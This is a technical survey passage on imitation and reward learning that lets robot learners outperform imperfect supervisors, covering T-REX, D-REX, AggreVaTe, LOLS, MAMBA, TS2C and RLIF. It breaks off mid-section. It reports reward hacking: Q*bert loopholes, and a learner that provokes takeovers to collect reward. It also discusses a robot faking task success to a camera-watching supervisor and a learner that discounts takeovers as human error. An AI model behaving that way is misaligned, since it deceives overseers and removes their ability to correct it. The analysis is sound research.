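Filtering can remove a habit that averaging would reinforce. The operator with the jammed gear pushes it in 70 of 100 takeovers and backs off in 30. A reviewer who judges each correction accurately 80% of the time and discards the ones that look bad will keep about 14 pushes and 24 retreats. A learner that copies the most common remaining correction will then back off, and succeed 90% of the time. If the reviewer were right only 65% of the time, pushes would still outnumber retreats. The reviewer has to be right more often than the operator is wrong, which here means more than 70% of the time.

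The operator could do the reviewing if they judge better than they act. But someone who believes in pushing will probably approve of it on review too. A record of which attempts succeeded would avoid this problem, and keeping only the successes leaves about 14 pushes and 27 retreats. No filter helps if the operator never retreats, because a filter can only keep actions that someone took.

Filtering matters for takeovers because corrections vary so much in quality, as Teegavarapu and colleagues measured and as *ROVE* (2026) assumes when training humanoid robots. The methods differ mainly in where they get their judgment:

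- *Quality over Quantity* (2026) keeps the demonstrations that most help a learner reproduce a small set of good examples, so it relies on whoever chose that set.
- *SARM* (2025) gives more weight to actions that a separately trained program rates as progress, so it relies on that program and on the people who labelled its training data.
- *CUPID* (2025) estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's measured success. It also found that intuitive measures of quality sometimes gave worse results than choosing demonstrations at random.

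*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a success or failure label for each whole episode. Its program links moments from different episodes when the camera images look alike and the gripper is in the same state. It then works backwards from the successful endings to estimate the fewest steps from each moment to success. The learner copies only the short stretches of action that bring success closer, so it can learn from a good recovery in a failed episode and ignore a fumble in a successful one. The program's progress estimates correctly fell in 92 of 100 stretches that people had picked out as setbacks. After a few rounds of training, the robots succeeded 91% of the time on four precise tasks.

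A method like this can beat every episode it learns from. Suppose one operator reaches the slot in 5 seconds but takes 15 to insert the part, while another takes 12 seconds to reach it and 4 to insert. Their attempts last 20 and 16 seconds. A learner that copies the faster half of each needs 9 seconds, provided the first half ends in a position from which the second can begin. Each half is still something a person did, and the learner depends on the success label and on matching camera images to identify which halves to keep. A learner can also use a ranking of demonstrations to infer the supervisor's goal, which could take it beyond the actions in its data.

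## Can the learner work out what the supervisor was trying to do, and do it better?

Inverse reinforcement learning lets a learner pursue the supervisor's goal instead of repeating the supervisor's actions. The learner infers a reward that would explain the supervisor's behaviour, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise that reward. For example, an operator who steers a gear towards its shaft and misses has still shown where the gear should go. A learner that infers this could take a straighter path than the operator did.

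The limit on how well a learner can do by copying doesn't apply here, because nothing in the second step keeps the learner's actions close to the supervisor's. How well the learner does depends instead on whether it inferred the right reward.

### From behaviour to a reward

Researchers often write the unknown reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a situation such as the distance to the slot or the force on the gear:

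R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

To find the weights, the learner has to assume something about how the supervisor's choices depend on the reward. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better actions more often but not always. The probability P(a | s) that the supervisor chooses action a in state s is then proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). During training, the learner looks for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable.

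Inferring what the supervisor was trying to do often gets the learner only to the supervisor's own level. Suppose the operator pushes harder in 70% of gear jams and backs off in the rest. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will infer that the operator values pushing more than backing off, by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It will then push every time, just like a learner that copies the operator's most common action. The operator wanted the gear in place and was wrong about how to get it there, but the learner treats that mistake as a preference.

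Standard inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so a poor demonstrator produces a poor learner. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) call this a critical flaw. They mention one earlier solution, Syed and Schapire's 2008 proof that a learner can be guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator if it is told in advance which features are good and which are bad.

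### Learning from a ranking

The method that Brown and colleagues propose, T-REX, needs a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each situation, and adding these up over an episode gives a predicted return, G. For two episodes A and B, the predicted chance that B is the better one is

P(B better than A) = exp(G_B) / [exp(G_A) + exp(G_B)]

If the network predicts returns of 1 for A and 3 for B, the probability that B ranks higher is 88%. Training raises this probability when B does rank higher. The network only has to learn what makes some demonstrations better than others, without rating any of them highly, and what it learns may still hold beyond the best of them. If deeper insertion separates the better attempts from the worse ones, a fully inserted gear will get the highest reward even if nobody managed it.

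Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games. For each game, they took twelve demonstrations from a program saved at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. A network then inferred a reward from the ranked demonstrations, with the score and remaining lives hidden from the screen. A new program trained on that reward for 50 million frames.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX learner |
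|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The learner beat the best demonstration in seven games but scored zero in Hero, a maze game with several objectives. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would have scored lower.

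They also tested three simulated robots that had to run forward as far as possible. One, HalfCheetah, learned from nine very poor demonstrations, the best of which covered 12.5. The learner kept the demonstrations' crawling gait but sped it up, and covered 46.9. With better demonstrations, reaching 89.9, it covered 143.4. A program trained on the true reward covered 199.

The four-legged Ant robot did much worse. The learner covered only 7.3 after training on 40 demonstrations, the best of which covered 54.6. A form of behavioural cloning covered 26.6 from the same data. A program trained on the true reward covered 182, so the task was learnable. Brown and colleagues attributed the failure to an inferred reward that did not track the true one closely enough.

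Those rankings used true scores, so they were as accurate as a perfect judge's. In a further test, paid online workers watched pairs of videos and picked the better performance. The majority choice matched the true scores for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. The learner still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It succeeded in Beam Rider with 63% agreement but scored almost nothing in Enduro with 59%. The workers never had to play, so this is fairly direct evidence that a learner can use people's skill at judging to play better than the demonstrations in its data. The evidence would be stronger if the workers had ranked their own attempts, as a supervisor reviewing takeovers would.

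When novice humans supplied the demonstrations, again ranked by true score, the learner beat the best demonstration in three of five games. In Video Pinball it scored about 20,000, compared with 4,210 for the best demonstration. It did worse than the best demonstration in Ms Pacman and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Both games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze.

### Making the ranking automatically

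*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that doesn't need a human to rank the demonstrations. D-REX first clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone many times, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. More randomness generally means worse performance, so D-REX ranks the runs by how much randomness was added and applies T-REX to the ranked runs.

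The D-REX experiments used ten unranked demonstrations for each Atari game and five levels of noise, with 20 runs at each level. For the simulated robots, they used a single demonstration and 20 levels of noise. The learner beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, its return was 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. It failed to do so on Pong, where the best demonstration scored 14, the plain clone averaged 8.6 and the D-REX learner averaged −9.5.

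Adding noise can show that the demonstrator's behaviour is better than acting at random, but it can't show which of the demonstrator's habits are mistakes. The clone of a driver who always brakes late will brake late most reliably when there is no noise, and D-REX ranks those runs highest. The inferred reward may then treat late braking as part of the goal.

Both methods date from 2019, and later work has varied where the ranking comes from. In *Genetic Imitation Learning by Reward Extrapolation* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and Chen splice together pieces of one good demonstration and one bad one, then rank the results by how much came from the good one. They report more accurate rewards than T-REX when demonstrations are scarce. But their good demonstration came from a program near the end of its training, so their method starts from a higher level than T-REX did. The formula for comparing two episodes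 is also now standard in training chatbots on human preferences.

### When the learner is sure to win

The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which the learner is certain to outperform the demonstrator. Let π* be the best possible policy under the true reward, and let e be the largest error in the inferred reward in any situation. Let d be the largest gap between the learner and π* in the discounted total of any one feature. If the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, the learner wins whenever

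J(π*) − J(demonstrator) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return, and the right side is the most the learner can fall short of that return. The term with e appears because the inferred reward may be too high by e at every step the learner takes and too low by e at every step of the best policy. With discounting, an error of e per step adds up to at most e / (1 − γ).

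Suppose γ = 0.9, so 1 / (1 − γ) = 10. Suppose also that the best policy earns 9 and the demonstrator earns 5, a shortfall of 4. If d = 1 and e = 0.1, the right side is 1 + 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 3, so the condition holds and the learner earns at least 6. If the demonstrator earned 7 instead, the shortfall would be only 2, and the learner would no longer be guaranteed to earn more than the demonstrator, though it still might. Doubling e to 0.2 raises the right side to 5, which is more than the original shortfall of 4, so the guarantee no longer holds for the weaker demonstrator either.

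So the demonstrator must be poor enough, the inferred reward accurate enough and the optimiser good enough. The quantity d is meant to capture how good the optimiser is, although a learner with the wrong reward may end up in the wrong places however well it optimises. If the learner finds the best policy for the inferred reward, the proof no longer needs d, and the learner in the first example earns at least 7.

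The condition is hard to use in practice because checking it requires knowing the true reward. It also makes weak demonstrators look more helpful than they probably are. They are easier to beat, but their demonstrations may reveal less about what they were trying to do, which would make e larger.

Rankings help keep e small. A reward of zero everywhere makes every demonstration look optimal, but a ranking that puts one demonstration above another rules it out. Brown and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, each random, correct comparison halves the set of rewards that are still possible, so seven comparisons leave less than 1% of the original set.

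### Corrections as clues to the goal

A correction also indicates that the supervisor preferred it to what the learner was doing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues used this preference to teach a robot arm during a task. In their example, the arm carries a mug too high above a table, and a person pushes it down. An ordinary compliant robot gives way to the push and then returns to its original path, so the person has to keep pushing. Their robot treats the push as evidence that its objective was wrong.

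The robot first works out what path the person seems to want by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. It then compares the two paths and updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × [Φ(wanted path) − Φ(planned path)]

Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the heights along the planned path add up to 30 and those along the path the person wants add up to 24. With α = 0.05, the weight on height changes by 0.05 × (24 − 30) = −0.3. The robot now penalizes height and plans a lower route for the rest of the task. It may go lower than the person pushed it, and it can apply the same weight at a second table where nobody has corrected it. A learner that copied the push would have learned only to move down at that point.

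Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tried the robot on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it low and keeping it away from a laptop. They spent less time and effort correcting this robot than a compliant one that didn't learn, and it came closer to the desired behaviour, but they didn't find it any more predictable. The researchers had chosen the goals, shown participants the ideal path and given the robot the two features that mattered in each task. The study supports the idea that corrections carry information about goals, but it didn't test whether the robot could outperform a person doing the same job.

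People also push imprecisely. Someone who presses the mug down may also tilt it, and the robot will then learn that tilting is good. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) calls this unintended learning and proposes updating only the feature the person most likely meant to change. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several corrections together instead of one at a time, and *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines corrections with other kinds of feedback.

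Takeovers by teleoperation are probably even noisier. Many of the takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded made things worse, so a learner that treated every correction as evidence of the goal would often have moved its weights in the wrong direction. The timing of a takeover may be more reliable evidence, and a learner can build a reward from that too.

### Telling goals from mistakes

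The main objection is that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make the general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and many different pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy.

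For the operator who pushes harder when a gear jams, the possible explanations include these:

- The operator wants the gear in place and wrongly believes that pushing works.
- The operator wants to push things and is very good at it.
- The operator wants the gear to stay out, and always chooses the action that looks worst for that aim.
- The operator wants nothing and pushes out of reflex.

The explanations can be made to predict the same action in every situation, so watching the supervisor for longer won't show which one is right. In fact, any reward is consistent with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

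The learner could do much worse than the best policy. Suppose the worst policy, under the least favourable reward, would score 100 points less than the best policy for that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the learner chooses, there is some reward consistent with the observations under which it would score at least 50 points less than the best policy.

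When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so preferring the simplest explanation can't distinguish a person's goal from its opposite. The "wants nothing" explanation is also very short, since it only lists what the person does. They also argue that the sensible explanation must be longer, because it has to specify how strong every human bias is. This last step is a conjecture, and the point about opposites doesn't depend on it. It is weaker than the rest because a sensible explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to account for something as complicated as human behaviour.

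The objection still partly applies to rankings, because ranking is behaviour too. A person who consistently prefers the showier of two grasps will mislead T-REX, just as a clumsy operator misleads a learner that copies. But learning from rankings assumes that the supervisor judges well rather than acts well, and that assumption seems easier to satisfy.

### How much does the learner need to assume?

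People infer each other's goals all the time, so the problem can't be hopeless in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They hope a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, would let a machine infer goals too.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two assumptions. The first is that the person is close to optimal, which rules out the explanation that reverses both the person's goal and their planning. The second is that the learner already knows the person's goal in some tasks, and that the person plans the same way in similar ones. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Someone who knows that people underestimate how long work takes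 won't conclude that the student wanted to miss it. A learner that attributes the delay to impatience might decide that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

In simulated navigation tasks, learning a person's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But learning them required replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network, which lost far more accuracy than learning the biases gained.

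The second assumption suits takeover training quite well. An operator could use the SpaceMouse on a few simple tasks with known goals, such as touching a marked point, and the learner could measure how the operator's movements usually go wrong. The learner could then allow for those errors when it interprets a takeover. This would help with overshooting and delay, but not with a mistaken belief about jammed gears, because such a belief wouldn't affect how the operator touches a point.

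Assuming the right kind of error seems to matter a lot. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, someone who plans only a few steps ahead may take a nearby reward because they haven't considered a larger one further away. A learner that assumes they considered both will conclude that the distant one isn't worth much.

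A model of human error needn't be perfect, however. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that, under certain conditions,

average squared error in the inferred weights ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the gap between the assumed model of the person and their real behaviour, averaged over the situations they visit. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one set of weights from another. Halving D halves the bound, so a more accurate model of the person gives a tighter guarantee. The main condition is roughly that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes them more likely to choose vanilla. Many common biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

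Without that condition, a tiny error in the model can cause a very large error in the reward. The proof uses a case where the person's biases fall on exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

This is a good reply to the worry that small modelling errors are always fatal. It only partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that the data would identify the true reward if the model of the person were right. Someone still has to supply a roughly correct model, and behaviour alone can't confirm that it is correct.

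### Optimising the wrong reward

A slightly wrong reward can do more harm than its average error suggests, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose an inferred reward is correct for 999 of 1,000 behaviours, and the best of those 999 is worth 1. The remaining behaviour has an inferred reward of 1.5 but a true value of −1. The average error is only 0.0025, but a good optimiser will choose that one behaviour. The condition for D-REX therefore uses the largest error in any situation. A learner that copies people has much less of this problem, because it stays close to what people have done.

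In the Atari experiments, the reward that T-REX inferred for Pong favoured long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, the T-REX learner found that it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. The D-REX learner exploited a known loophole in the same game that gives almost unlimited points. Both Q*bert results count as successes because the score went up, but the game's designers presumably didn't intend it to be played either way. The reward that T-REX inferred for Q*bert also tracked the true score poorly, so the size of its improvement was partly luck.

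A supervisor who keeps watching can catch some of these failures. A ranking collected before training covers only the behaviour that existed then, whereas a takeover provides new evidence just where the optimiser has found a flaw. This works only if the learner keeps treating takeovers as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot serving an irrational person's inferred goals as well as possible might take control away from that person. A learner that was sure of its reward could likewise treat a takeover as another human error. The supervisor also has to notice that something is wrong, and a robot that holds a part in front of the camera so that the part only looks inserted may fool a person watching through the same camera.

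## Can the learner improve by comparing what would follow from each action?

A learner that can observe the real reward can compare actions without working out what the supervisor wanted. It can try an action, let the supervisor take over and finish the task, and record the return that follows as a measure of that action. It doesn't need to know what the supervisor did after taking over. After enough trials, it knows which actions leave the supervisor in a good position, including some that the supervisor would never have chosen.

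### The policy improvement step

The policy improvement step is to choose, in every situation, the action with the highest Q, assuming that the supervisor does everything afterwards:

new policy(s) = the action a with the largest Q(s, a)

With the jammed gear, the new policy backs off even if the supervisor always pushes harder, which voting and filtering could never achieve.

If the values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as the supervisor in every situation. This follows from the performance difference lemma, because the new policy never chooses an action with a negative advantage as long as the supervisor's own action is always an option.

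The step compares single actions, assuming the supervisor finishes the episode after each one. If backing off helps only when someone then rotates the gear, and the supervisor never rotates it, backing off will look useless. Repeating the step with the improved policy in the supervisor's place could discover that backing off and then rotating works, but the supervisor would no longer be finishing the episodes.

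### Letting the supervisor finish

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) turned this idea into a training method called AggreVaTe. The supervisor performs the task in the first round, and each episode after that runs as follows.

1. The learner acts until a randomly chosen step.
2. It tries some action in the situation it has reached.
3. The supervisor takes over and finishes the episode.
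4. The learner records the situation, the action and the return that followed.

The learner then retrains on all its records to prefer actions with high returns.

DAgger treats all disagreements with the supervisor equally, and AggreVaTe corrects this by recording the return that follows an action. Ross and Bagnell illustrate DAgger's flaw with a car driving along the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the supervisor would hold the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a DAgger learner might reduce its error rate by driving off the cliff. AggreVaTe would record a very low return for the same action.

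Leaving out a term that vanishes with more rounds, the guarantee for an episode of T steps is

J(learner) ≥ J(supervisor) − T(ε_class + ε_regret)

ε_regret measures how much the learner loses while it is still learning, and it shrinks with more rounds. ε_class measures the shortfall of the best policy the learner's model can represent. Ross and Bagnell measure that shortfall against the best action in each situation, so it can't be negative, and their theorem guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the supervisor. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) measures it against the supervisor's own actions, so it can be negative. If the best available policy gains 0.05 points per step over the supervisor, ε_class is −0.05, and after 100 steps a fully trained learner finishes at least 5 points ahead of the supervisor.

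*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017) reports neural-network learners that outperformed imperfect supervisors in simulated robot control. The supervisors were programs, which suits the method because each episode scores only one action and the supervisor has to recover from whatever the learner tried. With a human safety driver, this would be slow and sometimes dangerous.

AggreVaTe can also fail when the supervisor is much more skilled than the learner. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. Suppose the supervisor would earn 95 points on the narrow road and 80 on the long one, while the learner could earn at most 10 on the narrow road and 75 on the long one. AggreVaTe compares the supervisor's scores, so it trains the learner to take the narrow road, even though the learner could do better on the long one. The policy improvement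 guarantee doesn't apply because the learner can't carry out the best action in every situation it meets.

### Letting the learner finish some of the time

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) presents LOLS, a method in which the supervisor completes the task with probability β and the learner completes it otherwise. The records therefore partly reflect what the learner can do by itself.

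Let G be the total, over all steps, of what the learner could gain by changing its decision at that step alone. Chang and colleagues prove that

β × [J(supervisor) − J(learner)] + (1 − β) × G ≤ error

The error shrinks with training, though not always to zero. Suppose the error is 1 and β is 0.5. If the learner performs as well as the supervisor, G is at most 2, so no single change would help much. If the learner is 10 points ahead, G can be as large as 12. The learner therefore either keeps up with the supervisor and has few easy improvements left, or is already well ahead and may have many.

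The main test was parsing, in which a program reads a sentence and decides which word each other word depends on. The supervisors were three kinds of program. One always made the best decision, one did so only in obvious cases and otherwise chose arbitrarily, and one always chose arbitrarily. The scores below are the percentages of words that the learner linked to the right word.

| Who finishes | Optimal supervisor | Mediocre supervisor | Arbitrary supervisor |
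|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Coin toss | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

The learner's score depended heavily on the supervisor's quality when only the supervisor finished, but hardly at all with the coin toss. The supervisor plays no part in the bottom row, so the differences there are presumably due to chance. When the supervisor was perfect, tossing a coin lowered accuracy in labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on from 95.6% to 94.1%.

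These learners trained on sentences with known correct answers, so they could measure the result of every decision exactly. Even so, improvement can be slow. Chang and colleagues construct a problem with T decisions in which a learner that changes one decision at a time may have to keep updating until no single change helps, and the number of updates this takes grows like 2ᵀ. For 30 decisions, that is on the order of a billion updates. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts LOLS to language models. Instead of using the coin toss, its learner trains with AggreVaTeD for a set number of rounds and then switches to reinforcement learning.

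### Complementary skills

A learner can be worse than its supervisor overall and still do part of the task better. Suppose a robot has to pick up a part and then insert it, and failing at either stage ends the attempt. The learner succeeds at 95% of pickups and 60% of insertions, and the supervisor at 80% and 90%. If the stages are independent, their success rates are:

- learner alone: 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%
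- supervisor alone: 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%
- learner picking up, supervisor inserting: 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

The policy improvement step compares the learner's and the supervisor's ways of acting at each stage. If the supervisor finishes the task, the learner's way of picking up leads to success 85.5% of the time, compared with 72% for the supervisor's. At the insertion stage, the supervisor's way succeeds 90% of the time and the learner's 60%. The learner should therefore keep its way of picking up and change only how it inserts. Copying the supervisor at both stages would make its pickups worse and bring its overall success rate to 72%.

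The learner and supervisor reach 85.5% together, and the learner can't match that alone until it can insert as well as the supervisor. But it can beat the supervisor's 72% before then if it succeeds at more than 76% of insertions, since 0.95 × 0.76 is just over 72%.

Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, extend the idea to several supervisors. Their method, MAMBA, values each situation by the supervisor who would do best from there:

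f(s) = the largest of V₁(s), V₂(s), …

The ideal policy then takes the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the value of f in the next situation. Cheng and colleagues prove that this policy does at least as well as every supervisor, whatever situation it starts from.

A simpler rule would give control to whichever supervisor has the highest current value. If the two sets of skills in the example belonged to two supervisors, this rule would put the better inserter in control at the start, by 0.72 to 0.57, and again before the insertion, by 0.90 to 0.60. The result would be 72%. Looking one step ahead gives 85.5%, because it separates the quality of the pickup from what happens later. However, Cheng and colleagues give a case where the simpler rule does better. They also describe a series of forks where one supervisor always goes left and the other always goes right. Each earns ½,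 while switching between them once earns ¾ and switching twice earns 1.

In practice, the learner has to estimate the supervisors' values by letting each one finish episodes. Errors in these estimates lower the performance that MAMBA guarantees, and systematic errors don't disappear with more rounds of training. Adding supervisors also leaves fewer episodes for each. In simulated control tasks with up to eight half-trained programs as supervisors, adding strictly weaker ones still helped, though less for the more complicated robots.

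MAMBA also has a setting, λ, for how far ahead the learner looks. At 0 the learner takes the one-step approach of AggreVaTe, and at 1 it does full reinforcement learning. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, a learner with λ = 0 clearly outperformed its supervisor but fell short of the best possible score. A setting of 0.9 did better than 0, but 0.5 did worst, so looking further ahead didn't always help. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) criticises MAMBA for needing a lot of data and depending on the quality of its supervisors. It extends the set of supervisors so that a learner can continue to improve when they are all poor.

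### Taking over because of the action or the expected outcome

In AggreVaTe and MAMBA, takeovers happen at random times. Someone supervising a car for safety takes over for a reason, and that reason affects which improvements the learner gets to try.

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a driving program as the supervisor. In its method, EGPO, the program takes over when it would have been unlikely to choose the learner's action. The learner trains on a driving reward, with a penalty for causing too many takeovers. Without the penalty, the learner learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because the program would then take over and collect the reward. When tested without the program, that learner never reached its destination.

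With the penalty, the learner was safer than its supervisor and about as successful. It had 0.56 collisions per test drive, compared with 1.26 for the supervisor, and succeeded on 85% of drives, compared with 86%. When Peng and colleagues used supervisors that succeeded on only 60% or 30% of drives, the learners also got worse.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, illustrate why with a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The learner wants to overtake, but the cautious supervisor would stay behind. A supervisor that takes over whenever their actions differ will stop every attempt, and the learner will never complete an overtaking manoeuvre. In their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), the supervisor takes over only if

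V(s) − Q(s, learner's action) > ε

V and Q are returns under the supervisor's policy, and ε is the loss the supervisor will tolerate. The learner may continue if pulling out is unlikely to end much worse than staying behind. Ten neural networks estimate Q, and the supervisor also takes over when their estimates differ too much, because disagreement suggests that the situation is unfamiliar.

This lets the learner do things the supervisor wouldn't do, but the supervisor's judgment still depends partly on its own driving skill. Q measures how good it is for the learner to pull out if the supervisor drives from then on. If the supervisor would calmly return to its lane, pulling out lowers the value only a little, and the supervisor allows it. A supervisor that would handle the situation badly gives pulling out a low value and blocks it, even if the learner could have overtaken safely.

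Disagreement can be a poor guide to value in other tasks too. In *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, He and Li (2026) replaced single steps in a small language model's mathematical reasoning with steps from a stronger model. The small model then finished each solution 128 times. In failed attempts, the replacements raised the chance of a correct answer by 6.4 percentage points on average, while the small model's own steps lowered it by 2.1. In successful attempts, the replacements added 0.7 points and the small model's own steps added 3.2. Sorting the attempts by outcome explains part of this contrast, because helpful steps are more common in successful attempts. But within the successful attempts, steps to which the stronger model assigned high probability were, if anything, slightly less useful.

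### What the theorems guarantee

Xue and colleagues prove a theorem for each takeover rule. Both concern J(pair), the return of the learner and supervisor sharing control during training. If the supervisor takes over when actions differ, J(pair) lies within this distance of J(supervisor), above or below:

√2 × (1 − β) × R_max × √(H − ε) / (1 − γ)²

Here β is the share of their disagreement that occurs while the supervisor has control, so it differs from the β in LOLS. R_max is the largest reward for one step, H measures how varied the supervisor's actions are, and ε is now the strictness of the takeover rule.

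The upper limit on the pair's return is above the supervisor's return, often far above it. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 points. If β is 0.5 and √(H − ε) is 1, the limit is about 7,071 points above the supervisor's return, so it rules out nothing. Xue and colleagues take the limit as a sign that a weak supervisor holds the pair back, but the argument that this kind of takeover hinders learners depends on the overtaking example and the experiments.

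For takeovers based on expected outcome, the theorem gives only a lower limit:

J(pair) ≥ J(supervisor) − ε / (1 − γ)

Xue and colleagues also state a version that multiplies the last term by 1 − β. The proof uses the performance difference lemma again. A step has an average advantage of zero when the supervisor acts and at least −ε when the supervisor lets the learner act. Summing −ε over all discounted steps gives −ε / (1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the pair ends up at most 10 points below the supervisor, and the bound doesn't limit how far above it can end up. But ε was 1.2 in the driving experiments, which allows a shortfall of 120 points. The supervisor in Peng and colleagues' similar task earned only about 392 points per drive, even before discounting.

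Neither theorem guarantees how well the learner drives alone. A separate result limits the gap between the learner and the pair, and the limit shrinks as takeovers become rarer. TS2C therefore also penalises the learner for causing takeovers. *UOPD* (2026), which trains language models to carry out tasks over many turns, compares the pair with the learner instead. Its theorem relates the pair's gain over the learner to how much better or worse each correction is than the action it replaced, so a takeover that replaces a good action with a worse one reduces the gain.

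### Results with strong, medium and weak supervisors

Xue and colleagues trained learners on 100 simulated road scenes and tested them on 50 others. The supervisors were copies of one driving program saved at three stages of its training. TS2C learners reached a similar level within 200,000 steps whichever supervisor they had, so they outperformed the medium and weak supervisors. EGPO learners trained with those two did much worse and stayed close to their supervisors' level. The TS2C learners also had fewer accidents during training.

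TS2C and EGPO differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the takeover rule. Xue and colleagues isolated it by changing only that rule in TS2C, basing takeovers on differing actions instead, and the modified version performed poorly.

Xue and colleagues also tested three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. TS2C beat SAC, a standard reinforcement learning method with no supervisor, on all three. EGPO did best at balancing a pendulum but did poorly at hopping and walking. The pendulum has only one control, and they suggest that the best action was never far from the supervisor's. In hopping and walking, good actions can differ considerably from the supervisor's, so EGPO blocks more of them. Unlike the driving comparison, the MuJoCo comparison did not vary the supervisor's strength.

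Much of the improvement over weak supervisors probably comes from the reward. The strong driving supervisor was trained with reinforcement learning, so a learner with the same reward and enough practice could presumably outperform the weak one without help. The supervisor made learning faster and safer. With a medium supervisor, TS2C earned a higher return than reinforcement learning alone and had fewer accidents during training.

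Later work has tried other criteria for taking over. In Huang, Li and colleagues' *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a program takes over when the car gets too close to other traffic, and the threshold adapts as the learner becomes safer. In simulated lane changes, the learner drove 6.9% faster and crashed 75% less often than one trained by a standard safe reinforcement learning method.

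The supervisors in all these comparisons were programs. Peng and colleagues also ran a small test with a human supervisor on a single map, and the learner reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, compared with about 185,000 for reinforcement learning without a supervisor. But that person took over when it felt necessary, not by comparing estimated returns. TS2C needs the environment's reward both to estimate those returns and to train the learner, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work where no reward is available. A human supervisor can't supply the missing numbers directly, although the timing of a takeover may give some information about them.

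## Can the moment of takeover teach more than the correction does?

A supervisor who can't score an action can still notice when a task is going badly. If takeovers tend to come at those moments, the learner can treat each one as a penalty and practise until it causes fewer. Its learning then depends mainly on how well the supervisor judges when to take over, so it might do well even if the corrections are poor.

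### Turning takeovers into a penalty

*RLIF* (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), by Luo and colleagues, keeps the takeover sessions of HG-DAgger but changes how the learner trains on them.

1. The learner acts, and the supervisor takes over at will.
2. The learner's last action before each takeover scores −1. Every other action scores 0, including the supervisor's own.
3. Every step joins the data, whoever was in control.
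4. The learner trains on all the data by reinforcement learning, which favours actions that lead to fewer or later takeovers.

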